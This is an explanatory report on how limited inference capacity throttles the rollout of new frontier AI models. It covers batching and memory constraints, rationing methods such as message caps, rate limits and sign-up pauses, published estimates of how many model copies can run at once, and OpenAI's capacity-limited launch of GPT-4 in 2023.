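# How inference capacity limits the use of newly released frontier AI models

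## What limits a new model's use at launch

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output. Chips in a data center perform inference whenever someone asks a chatbot a question or a program calls a model to edit a file. A developer's inference capacity for a model is the most output its chips can produce from that model in an hour. This limit matters most in the weeks after a release, when a new model attracts many users at once and the developer has little more hardware than it had before the release. Developers respond with launch limits, such as message caps, waitlists, higher prices and pauses on new sign-ups.

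Suppose a single release brings a capability jump, a large improvement in what models can do. The throttle hypothesis is the view that the new model's effects on the world will still arrive gradually if there are too few chips to run it for everyone who has a use for it, because people will use it less than they otherwise would.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is the closest published statement of the idea. It argues that a key influence on a model's impact on the day it is ready is how many copies the developer can run at once, where a copy is one instance working on one task or conversation. If better performance comes from using 100 times as much inference on each task, the developer can run only a hundredth as many copies. The essay also argues that the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than human wages, which would give researchers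 time to study them and political leaders time to see them demonstrated before they transformed much. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* repeats the point about copies, and the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* uses it to argue against scenarios in which the first human-level AI immediately runs in enormous numbers.

For the hypothesis to be true, a chip shortage has to last long enough to matter and prevent uses that would have had large effects. If a developer can meet only a tenth of demand but serves the most valuable tenth, the model may still have most of the impact it would have had without a shortage.

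### How chips produce text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word. Chips process each request in two stages. During prefill, they process the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache for later use. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (Yan, Chao and colleagues, 2026) notes that prefill is typically limited by arithmetic and decode by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processing units.

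Decode needs so much memory bandwidth because the chips have to read the model's weights, its trained parameters, from memory for each new token, but do relatively little arithmetic with them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the read time for Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so one full read takes about 0.87 milliseconds. In this simplified calculation, the rack spends that time at every step, whether it is serving one person or several hundred.

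The remedy is batching, in which the chips serve many users together so that one read of the weights yields a token for each of them. By Epoch AI's formula, the memory traffic for 800 users with 8,000-token prompts takes about 1.3 milliseconds a step, roughly 50% longer than for one user, and each step produces 800 times as many tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured the gain on a single Nvidia H100 chip running a small model, Qwen3-8B. The chip produced about 140 tokens a second when it handled requests one at a time, 3,377 in fixed batches of 32, and 17,686 when the software kept admitting new requests as old ones finished. Batching also added delay, with recorded latency rising from 1.8 to 6.5 seconds.

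Batching stops paying at some point. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out the simplest case, a model on one chip with short prompts. Let N be the number of parameters, p the bytes that each parameter takes up, B the chip's memory bandwidth, C the arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b the number of requests in the batch. Then:

time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

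The term pN/B is the time needed to read the weights, which is the same however many requests share the read. The term 2Nb/C is the time the arithmetic takes, at two operations per parameter for each request. The two are equal when b = pC/(2B). A smaller batch leaves the arithmetic units partly idle, while a larger one makes every user wait longer without raising the chip's total output.

Memory often runs out before the batch gets that big. Each conversation needs its own key-value cache, which grows with every token and which the chips must reread at every step. On an H100 running Qwen3-14B, Verma found room for 245,088 tokens of cache alongside the weights. That works out to 119 conversations of 2,048 tokens, or 7 of 32,768. The shortage is worse with a larger model. *PipeMax* (2026) puts the cache for 512 requests of 1,024 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model at about 133 gigabytes,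 far more than a single chip can hold.

Long conversations use up memory bandwidth as well as memory capacity. For the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, Erdil calculates that a user with 100,000 tokens of context has a 36-gigabyte cache, compared with 244 gigabytes for the model's weights. Once a batch holds more than about seven such users, the chips spend longer reading caches than weights. Bigger batches then stop helping, because the chips read the weights once for the whole batch but have to read each user's cache separately.

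Patel and Singh (2026) report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that compression in DeepSeek's recent models shrinks the cache by roughly a factor of ten, but they still conclude that memory is the decisive constraint. In some cases, though, arithmetic capacity is the limit instead. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation, a rack serving 8,000-token prompts reaches its arithmetic limit at about 870 simultaneous users, because the chips can use spare arithmetic capacity during decode to process other users' prompts. With 25,000-token prompts, it reaches that limit at 130 users.

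### Why reasoning and agents use so much more

Chat requires little compute compared with much of what people want from a frontier model. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate reasoning before its answer, and each token in that chain requires a separate decoding step, even if the user never reads it.

Agents, which work on a task by repeatedly calling tools such as a file editor or a search engine, also strain inference capacity. Each tool call adds its result to the conversation, and the model then processes the whole conversation again. Token use therefore grows with both the number of steps and the amount of context in each step (*FlowPlan*, 2026). *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 software-repair problems, four times each. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about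 code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. Most of the difference was input that the models processed repeatedly. Token use was also hard to predict, with some runs using up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task.

The factor of 1,200 overstates the gap in serving cost (what the developer pays to produce the output), because a provider can keep the cache from earlier steps and skip much of the repeated computation. The cache still occupies memory, though, and the chips have to read it for every new token. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported far smaller ratios from its own data in 2025. Agents used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and systems in which several agents work together used about 15 times as many. Part of the difference is probably that repairing a large codebase takes longer than most jobs.

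Longer prompts reduce the output that chips can produce. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce about 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, given prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which represent heavy agent use, the same chips could produce 500 million output tokens a second, one fortieth as much.

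### From chips to copies

Many copies of a model share the same chips, and the number that can work at once follows from how fast the chips produce tokens:

simultaneous copies = chips assigned × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

Some invented round figures will serve as an example. A developer assigns 10,000 chips to its new model. Each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second across all the users it serves, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. The fleet then produces 20 million tokens a second, enough for 400,000 copies. (Published estimates for real developers run as high as millions.)

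The figure of 2,000 tokens a second per chip is the least certain of these inputs because it depends heavily on the kind of work. Dividing Epoch AI's worldwide totals by the 3.4 million chips they cover gives about 5,900 tokens a second per chip for 8,000-token prompts, 1,800 for 25,000-token prompts and 150 for 128,000-token prompts. At 150 tokens a second per chip, the hypothetical fleet supports 30,000 copies instead of 400,000.

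The developer partly chooses how fast each copy runs. Slowing every copy to 25 tokens a second would double the number of copies but halve the work each does in an hour, so the total work would stay the same. Speeding them up uses more chip time. In Erdil's simplified model, serving at the highest possible speed takes about three times as much chip time per token as serving at the lowest cost.

The same fleet can also serve chat subscribers, and here average use matters. Demand rises and falls over the day, and operators keep some slack for surges. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work that caps utilization at 85% or 90%, and an average that includes the quiet hours will be lower. Suppose it is 60%. The fleet then produces 12 million tokens a second, or a little over a trillion a day. If the developer has 20 million subscribers, each one's equal share is about 52,000 tokens:

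| Tokens per message | Messages per subscriber per day |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 52 |
| 20,000 | about 2.6 |

The drop from 52 messages a day, more than most people would send, to fewer than three is a severe restriction. It comes entirely from how much more the model writes and processes for each message. A release that gets better answers from longer reasoning can therefore create a shortage on hardware that was ample for its predecessor. Heavy users worsen the shortage. A single copy of the model running around the clock at 50 tokens a second writes 4.3 million tokens a day, as much as 83 subscribers would get if capacity were shared equally.

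### Why supply cannot jump

Software companies are used to growing tenfold or a hundredfold at short notice. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, said in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that AI companies can't do this, because a hundredfold rise in users overnight would need more computing power than exists.

New chips take months to make. Epoch AI estimates that factories fabricate an AI chip's logic dies, which do the computing, about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and package them with memory about 8 weeks before. A chip that starts production on launch day is therefore nearly four months from shipment. Factories also have little spare capacity. The four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Patel and Singh cite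 an International Energy Agency projection that the memory shortage will last through at least the end of 2027. More factories would help, but Heim points out that a chipmaker can't afford to build a plant that then stands half empty, and that makers of the gas turbines that power data centers are just as wary of expanding after a decade of flat sales.

Electricity can take even longer to secure. According to Yan and colleagues, expanding the grid usually takes much longer than building a data center, and new projects face delayed or refused connections. Tech Brew (2026) reported in April that a cloud executive had described the power available through 2026 as "already all spoken for". Epoch AI concluded that financing, by contrast, is unlikely to be the immediate limit, based on how lenders have backed Anthropic's expansion.

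Developers could buy capacity before a launch, but they would have to guess at demand, which nobody can forecast well. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. He has signaled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than pay for idle chips.

A new model also gets only part of its developer's computing power. Heim mentions reports that about 60% of developers' computing power goes to research and development, which includes training the next model. Older models also need a share, because businesses have built products on them and can't all switch immediately. A developer can free capacity for a new model fairly quickly by taking it from these other uses. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to a source who spoke to Axios, and OpenAI dropped its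 video generator Sora partly to free computing power.

The other quick way is to rent an existing data center. In May 2026 Anthropic struck a deal for capacity from SpaceX and raised the API rate limits for its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). (An API is the paid interface through which software uses a model.) A single developer's supply can therefore rise abruptly if another company has chips to rent out. More chips may be available to rent now than in the spring. In late November 2026 the commentator Michael Parekh wrote in his newsletter, *AI: Reset to Zero*, that Anthropic was returning rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents. Global supply grows quickly but without such jumps. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing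 capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

### How developers ration a new model

When demand exceeds capacity somebody has to go without, and the developer's choice of tool determines who that is.

A message cap limits how much each subscriber can use a model in a set period, such as five hours or a week. Casual users rarely notice it. It mainly restricts people who use the model all day, whose use is hardest to cover with a flat monthly fee. As Heim explains, a heavy user of an ordinary internet service costs the provider little more than a light one, whereas ten times as much AI use costs roughly ten times as much. In spring 2026 Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run down faster during peak weekday hours, and some heavy users reported reaching a five-hour limit in 20 minutes. OpenAI set new daily limits on its Plus plan to prevent very long sessions. When a cap tightens at peak times,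 users move flexible work to the evening, and those who need the model during the American working day are hurt most.

An API rate limit caps the requests or tokens a business customer can use in a set period, often a minute. The limit lets a company test the new model but not run it across millions of documents or put it inside a popular product. This probably matters more for the throttle hypothesis than any cap on chat, since models will mostly do large-scale work through software.

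Waitlists, invite codes and sign-up pauses limit the number of users rather than how much each one uses. With a waitlist, the developer admits people in order of arrival or by its own priorities. With invite codes, existing users pass on access, which favors people who know someone inside. A sign-up pause shuts out all new customers to protect the service for existing ones. Developers using these methods give little weight to what an excluded person would have done with the model, unless they pick from the waitlist by intended use. Developers sometimes also hold back a model for safety reasons, which from outside can look much like a shortage of chips.

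Price excludes people who value the output at less than it costs, and people who would benefit but can't pay. A developer that rations by price alone turns away the uses that are worth least to their buyers, so much of the model's economic effect may survive a shortage. Caps and queues turn away valuable and trivial uses alike, so the same shortage could hold back more of that effect. Heim expects companies to raise prices eventually, but thinks they prefer rate limits for now so that everybody can try the product. Competition also makes any restriction risky. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Many plans combine price and caps by selling higher limits to people who pay more, as OpenAI did with a $100-a-month tier in April 2026.

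Routing is the least visible tool. The developer's software sends some requests to a smaller, cheaper model and reserves the large one for questions that seem to need it. ChatGPT's default setting, Auto, works this way. Anthropic made the smaller Claude Sonnet a default, according to Heim, and the head of its coding tool said the company had also lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Users aren't refused, but those who keep the default settings, or whose hard questions look easy, get weaker answers than the new model could give. Routing also makes a new model's use harder to measure, because a count of people using a chatbot in release week can include many whose questions never reached the new model.

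## Estimates of how many copies can run on launch day

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. When training ends, the developer could use the same chips to run many copies of the finished model. Several writers have estimated how many copies this would allow. Their answers range from thousands to billions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much computing power one copy needs and what counts as a copy.

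### Reusing the training chips

In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagined an AI system, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person working remotely could do. Training it would take 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs), and running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or a little over 300 million years. The computing power used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

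That result is an amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did a similar calculation for GPT-4. Davidson assumed that GPT-4's training run used 3×10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which implies that the chips performed 3×10^18 FLOP per second. Generating a token takes two operations for each of the model's roughly 500 billion parameters, or 10^12 FLOP, so the chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that each copy writes about ten words a second and counted each word as one token, which gives 300,000 copies. The same reasoning gave 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

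The count rises with each generation because of how training costs scale. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data and T the length of the training run in seconds. Training takes about 6ND operations, and producing one token afterwards takes about 2N. The training chips can therefore produce:

tokens per second = 6ND / (T × 2N) = 3D / T

The model's size cancels out of the estimate because a bigger model takes more computing power to run, but its developer also needed more chips to train it. In the time that training took, those chips could generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. With 10 trillion training tokens and 115 days of training, the formula gives Davidson's 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that each generation would train on ten times as much data, so the estimated number of copies also grew tenfold with each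 generation.

This calculation assumes that chips work as efficiently when serving a model as when training it. Training runs commonly reach 30% or 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for inference, which is often limited by memory bandwidth. Davidson's count could therefore be several times too high.

Dario Amodei estimated more loosely, in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, that developers could repurpose the resources used to train a powerful model to run "millions of instances" of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based this on the clusters expected by about 2027, and repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology*. If a copy working at ten times human speed counts as ten workers, millions of copies equal tens of millions of workers or more. Cotra and Piper estimate in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a developer's workforce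 would in effect grow 100,000-fold once AI can fully replace its employees.

### Why the answers differ so much

Estimates for future models diverge much further, because nobody knows what one copy will cost to run. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2030 with 2×10^29 FLOP, about the largest run that Epoch AI has projected for that year, over 100 days. Suppose also that a copy has to write ten words a second, or about 13 tokens. Four ways of costing a copy give these results:

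| Assumption | Copies at once |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in step with training compute | about 8,000 |
| The model has 100 times GPT-4's parameters and runs on 100 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million |
| A copy needs as much computation as a human brain, taken as 10^15 FLOP per second | about 22 million |
| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | about 6 billion |

(An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.)

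The lowest figure is hard to defend because it is based on the assumption that the ratio of training compute to compute per token stays the same as GPT-3's. By the formula above, that ratio depends only on the amount of training data, so a fixed ratio would mean a model trained in 2030 learned from no more text than GPT-3 did.

The highest figure assumes that gains in efficiency could keep cancelling out the growth of models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this assumption in *Situational Awareness* (2024) because GPT-4 then cost less to use through the API than GPT-3 had at its release. The calculation takes an estimate that ChatGPT was producing about 9 million tokens a second in 2024 and multiplies it by about 9,000, in line with the growth in training compute. The two middle figures are close largely by coincidence, since one depends on chip memory and the other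 on a very uncertain estimate of what the brain does. Better use of memory bandwidth alone would raise the chip-based figure from 20 million to 65 million.

The estimate also depends on the choice of ten words a second. People type about 52 words a minute, or 1.2 tokens a second. Measured against typing speed, Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 become 2.6 million. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same job, because it has to correct its mistakes or follows leads that a person would drop. If it needs 100 times as many, the number of human equivalents falls by a factor of 100.

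### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried a more direct method. It estimated how much text OpenAI could produce, then how many people it would take to do the same amount of work. OpenAI's main model at the time was GPT-5.

Epoch AI put OpenAI's total computing power at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, based on reporting by The Information, with 44%, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, running models. At realistic efficiency, those chips could do about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, so generating each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could therefore produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

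Epoch AI's second approach started from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and if the API added another 25%, OpenAI was producing about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. For comparison, Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

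Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But a token of GPT-5's output may not be worth a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also used software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day's work. The choice between these rates changes the answer more than thirtyfold:

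| Tokens per human workday | Digital workers |
|---|---|
| 240,000 (human thinking speed) | about 80 million |
| 800,000 (software tasks, low end) | about 24 million |
| 8 million (software tasks, high end) | about 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by 10^15 FLOP per second, the assumed rate of the human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers.

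These workers are units of daily output, not copies running at once. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, that supports 4.4 million copies running around the clock. The total output is about 70 times what Davidson calculated for GPT-4's training chips.

Epoch AI applied the estimate only to tasks that the models could already do, so it doesn't imply that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

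Whether 7 million copies is a lot depends on where they work. Frontier AI developers together had roughly 10,000 employees when Epoch AI made its estimate, so even 400,000 digital workers would outnumber them 40 to 1. But the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than 7 million. A chip shortage could leave most of the economy's demand unmet while a developer still had plenty of copies for its own research.

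The estimate is also more than a year old. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that worldwide capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate as worldwide capacity, and each task still took the same number of tokens, the estimate of 7 million digital workers would rise to about 32 million.

### Estimates for the whole world

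In October 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gave much larger estimates. It starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips factories can make. It uses projected memory shipments between 2025 and 2027 to estimate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be produced, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip could run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

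Agents based on today's most capable models, running nonstop, would supply as many working hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would run 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so one agent counts as about 4.2 employees. That implies roughly 33 million to 170 million frontier agents running at once. The same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run.

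These figures cover AI chips made worldwide over three years, including chips that developers will use for training and chips not yet installed in a data center. A single developer would have far fewer chips on launch day. If it held a fifth of them and used 44% of its share for inference, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, it could run about 3 million to 15 million frontier agents.

The assumption of a fifth is similar to one in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and that the leading developer would use 15% to 20% of them. Only 6% of that share would run AI researchers, but Dean still predicted 300,000 copies in early 2027, each producing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 at the end of the year, each producing 430.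 Dean's summary gives a rounder figure of about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed.

Several inputs to this forecast are speculative. Dean calls its split of the developer's computing power a best guess, and the copy counts depend on a specialized inference chip that Dean expected developers to design with AI's help. The forecast for the world's total chip supply has held up fairly well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported 15 million in January 2026. Dean's growth rate of 2.25-fold a year may prove too low. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, although growth in chip sales has slowed since 2024.

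Dean also shows why a count of copies means little without their speed. In one example, 1,000 of the hypothetical chips run 440,000 copies of a very large model, each at 45 tokens a second. The same chips could instead run 1,000 copies, each at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

### Ord's argument for fewer copies

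All these counts fall if a model needs more computation for each task. Toby Ord of Oxford University based an argument on this in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in early 2025. At the time, reports from inside the leading developers suggested that scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, was bringing only modest gains beyond GPT-4's size. OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could do better on hard problems by reasoning for longer. Unlike pre-training, which a developer pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

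Ord's rule of thumb for comparing the two is:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using ten times as much inference on each task is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of pre-training, so using 100 times as much is worth 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times as much pre-training. The 0.7 comes from earlier research, which found that ten times as much inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training.

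With that hundredfold increase and a fixed number of chips, a developer could run 10,000 copies instead of a million, or keep a million copies running 100 times more slowly. In the second case, Amodei's copies would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed instead of 10 to 100 times. Either way, the developer would get 1% as much work done each day.

Ord also argues that, on earlier trends, the first AI systems to match people at a job would have cost much less than human labor. Their owner could have hired them out at a large profit and used it to rent chips for more copies. But every tenfold increase in inference per task can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use. After enough of these increases, the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, the owner would have no profit to spend on more copies until costs fell.

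The calculation holds if every task needs the extra inference, but many don't. Ord points out that a developer can use 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on a deep mathematical problem and no extra on an easy question. If 5% of tasks need 100 times as much inference and the rest need the usual amount, the average rises about sixfold, and the developer can handle about 17% as many tasks as before.

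The figure of 1% also overstates the loss compared with a larger model of equal ability. By the estimates in Ord's appendix, ten times as much pre-training produces a bigger model that takes about three times as much compute to run, so 25 times as much pre-training would produce one that takes about five times as much. On the same chips, the model that reasons for longer could therefore handle about a twentieth as many tasks as the bigger one. However, a developer that trained the bigger model would probably have bought more chips for the training and could then use them to serve it.

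Growth in computing power can also offset the drop in the number of copies. Ord suggests that leading developers may already have had 100 times the effective computing power of the first data centers that served GPT-4. If so, they could run about as many copies of a model that needs 100 times as much inference per task as could be run of GPT-4 at its launch.

A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 could do the same task with 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which cost $1 to $10 at its API price. So a model that reasons at length was already much cheaper than human labor on tasks within its ability. But a harder task that needed 100 times as many tokens would cost $100 to $1,000, more than the engineer. Ord's prediction about cost therefore remains plausible for work at the limit of a new model's ability, where it has to reason longest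 or make many attempts, even though the price of a given level of performance tends to fall later.

The argument fails if the developer uses most of the extra inference during training. Ord discusses this possibility at length, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. DeepMind had the program search through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network would choose alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process many times. After 40 days, the program was rated 5,185 with search. The network without search was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional.

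If this worked for language models, a developer could build some of the benefit of long reasoning into a model that answered quickly, and then run many copies of it as soon as training ended. The public might also have less warning, because the developer could make rapid progress internally before releasing anything. Ord was unsure whether it would work. In Go, the transfer was only partial, since the network alone remained far weaker than the network with search.

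### Would the developer use all its chips?

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a developer would not turn its training cluster over to running copies, because it would then have nowhere to train its next model. The magazine's "extremely rough" guess is that about 60% of a developer's computing power would serve customers, 30% would train the next model and 10% would go to experiments.

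It also argues that copies doing AI research would compete with experiments for the same chips. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limits research, an AI researcher is worth running only if its ideas are better than the best human's. Dean's forecast similarly has 35% of the leading developer's computing power going to experiments in late 2027 and only 6% to running AI researchers.

The objection gives reason to doubt that an entire training cluster would switch to running the new model on launch day, but it lowers the estimates less than one might expect. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers already counted only the 44% of OpenAI's computing power that ran models. Counting all of it would have raised the figure to about 16 million, a small change compared with the confidence interval, which spans a factor of 750. A more serious problem at launch is that customers of older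 models already use much of the inference capacity.

Karnofsky argues that even if the developer's own chips limit the number of copies, the copies could earn money to buy or rent more hardware. Their number could then quickly grow to billions. If a copy earns more in an hour than its chips cost to rent, the developer can outbid companies that use those chips less profitably. If two developers reach this point at the same time, they will bid against each other, but whoever wins will use the chips to run highly capable AI.

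The expansion would probably take longer than a launch week. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so competitors can't easily rent those chips for several years. There is little sign of a large idle reserve either, since demand still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Large blocks of capacity do sometimes become available, as in Anthropic's deal with SpaceX.

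The world's supply of AI chips also limits how many copies can run. OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents were about 7% of the 15 million that existed around the end of 2025. Using every AI chip in the world would have given it about 14 times as much computing power, so going from millions of copies to billions would have required new chips or much more efficient models.

Renting more chips also has to be profitable, so Ord's point about cost applies here too. At GPT-5's prices, renting more could have been profitable for tasks the model did well, if there were enough customers. If a new system costs more to run than the people it could replace, its developer has little commercial reason to rent chips for that work until the cost falls.

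## GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. On a practice version of the bar exam, it did better than about nine in ten of the people who sit the test. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, had beaten only about one in ten. Davidson estimates that the chips that trained GPT-4 could have run about 300,000 copies of it. OpenAI still rationed the model for more than a year.

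### The launch

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, described two ways to get the model. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month, could use it immediately, up to a message cap, while free accounts stayed on GPT-3.5. Developers who wanted to build it into software had to join a waitlist for the API. OpenAI invited some of them that day and planned to admit others gradually. The company warned that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained" and said it would adjust the message cap to demand, while adding capacity and making the model more efficient over the following months.

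Developers who got access had a default rate limit of 40,000 tokens and 200 requests a minute. If each request took 1,500 tokens, the token limit allowed about 27 requests a minute, or 38,400 a day. If a company had a million users who each made one such request a day, it could have answered fewer than 4% of those requests.

Even so, OpenAI could not have offered this allowance to everyone who wanted it. Millions of developers had asked for access by July. A customer running at the full limit would use about 670 tokens a second. Davidson calculated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run it at 3 million tokens a second, which would serve about 4,500 such customers, or 450,000 if the average customer used only 1% of the limit. This comparison overstates the load because it assumes that prompt tokens take as much computation as output tokens.

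### From 100 messages to 25

Sources disagree about GPT-4's first message caps. Users on OpenAI's forum reported in *Feedback on GPT-4 limits in ChatGPT Plus* that the cap started at 100 messages every four hours and then fell to 50. In another thread, *Are caps going up or down next week?*, a subscriber wrote that the cap had fallen since the day before from 100 every four hours to 25 every three. Subscribers there also copied OpenAI's notice from the ChatGPT website: "GPT-4 currently has a cap of 25 messages every 3 hours." OpenAI added that users should expect a lower cap the following week, and later changed the wording to "significantly lower caps".

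The GPT-4 message cap most likely went from 100 messages in four hours to 50 in four hours and then 25 in three hours, although the first two figures come only from users. If those figures are right, the allowance fell by two-thirds within days, from 25 messages an hour to about 8. The three-hour period comes from OpenAI's own notice, and *Chatbots put to the test in math and logic problems* (2023) also recorded it in May. The Decoder's *OpenAI doubles GPT-4 messages for ChatGPT Plus users* gives two hours instead, but OpenAI's notice is better evidence. OpenAI apparently never made the further cuts it had warned of, since the cap was still 25 when the company raised it in July.

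Many subscribers were angry that they had learned of the cap only after paying. Several who had been using GPT-4 to write code complained that when an answer was cut off halfway, asking it to continue used up a second message. One said the allowance lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The threads show that the cap stopped some people in the middle of paid work, but they can't show how many subscribers reached it, because people who post complaints are not typical subscribers.

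### Looser limits in the summer

On July 6, OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to every existing customer with a record of successful payments. The company said in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it planned to admit new developers by the end of the month and then raise rate limits "depending on compute availability".

Two weeks later, on July 19, OpenAI doubled the Plus cap from 25 to 50 messages every three hours, according to an OpenAI post that Search Engine Journal reproduced. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* now give the new limit as 40, probably because OpenAI changed the entry after it lowered the cap in November. Enforcement seems to have been loose that summer. Some subscribers had gone weeks without reaching the old cap, and others reported that they could send up to 200 messages in three hours.

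OpenAI may have been able to support the increase because it had more chips, a more efficient model or fewer users to serve. The Decoder suggested that a new version of GPT-4, labeled 0613, was responsible. It wrote much faster than the March version, though in The Decoder's tests it followed instructions less reliably and made more factual errors. Visits to ChatGPT also fell, from 1.8 billion in May to 1.4 billion in August, according to estimates by the web analytics company Similarweb that The Decoder reported later that year. Most of those visitors probably used the free model, but fewer visits would still have left more chips for GPT-4.

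On August 28, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which gave companies GPT-4 without a usage cap. When it released GPT-4 in March, OpenAI had said it might add a subscription level for people who wanted to use the model more. Some subscribers asked for one, and a user in *Less than 40 requests for paid service is not acceptable. GPT-4* offered to pay $100 a month. But the next plan OpenAI introduced, in January 2024, was for teams.

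### The November sign-up pause

The shortage returned after OpenAI's first developer conference, in early November. The company introduced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, and let subscribers build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by then, according to Quartz. On November 14, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pause in new Plus sign-ups because the surge in use "has exceeded our capacity", as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023).

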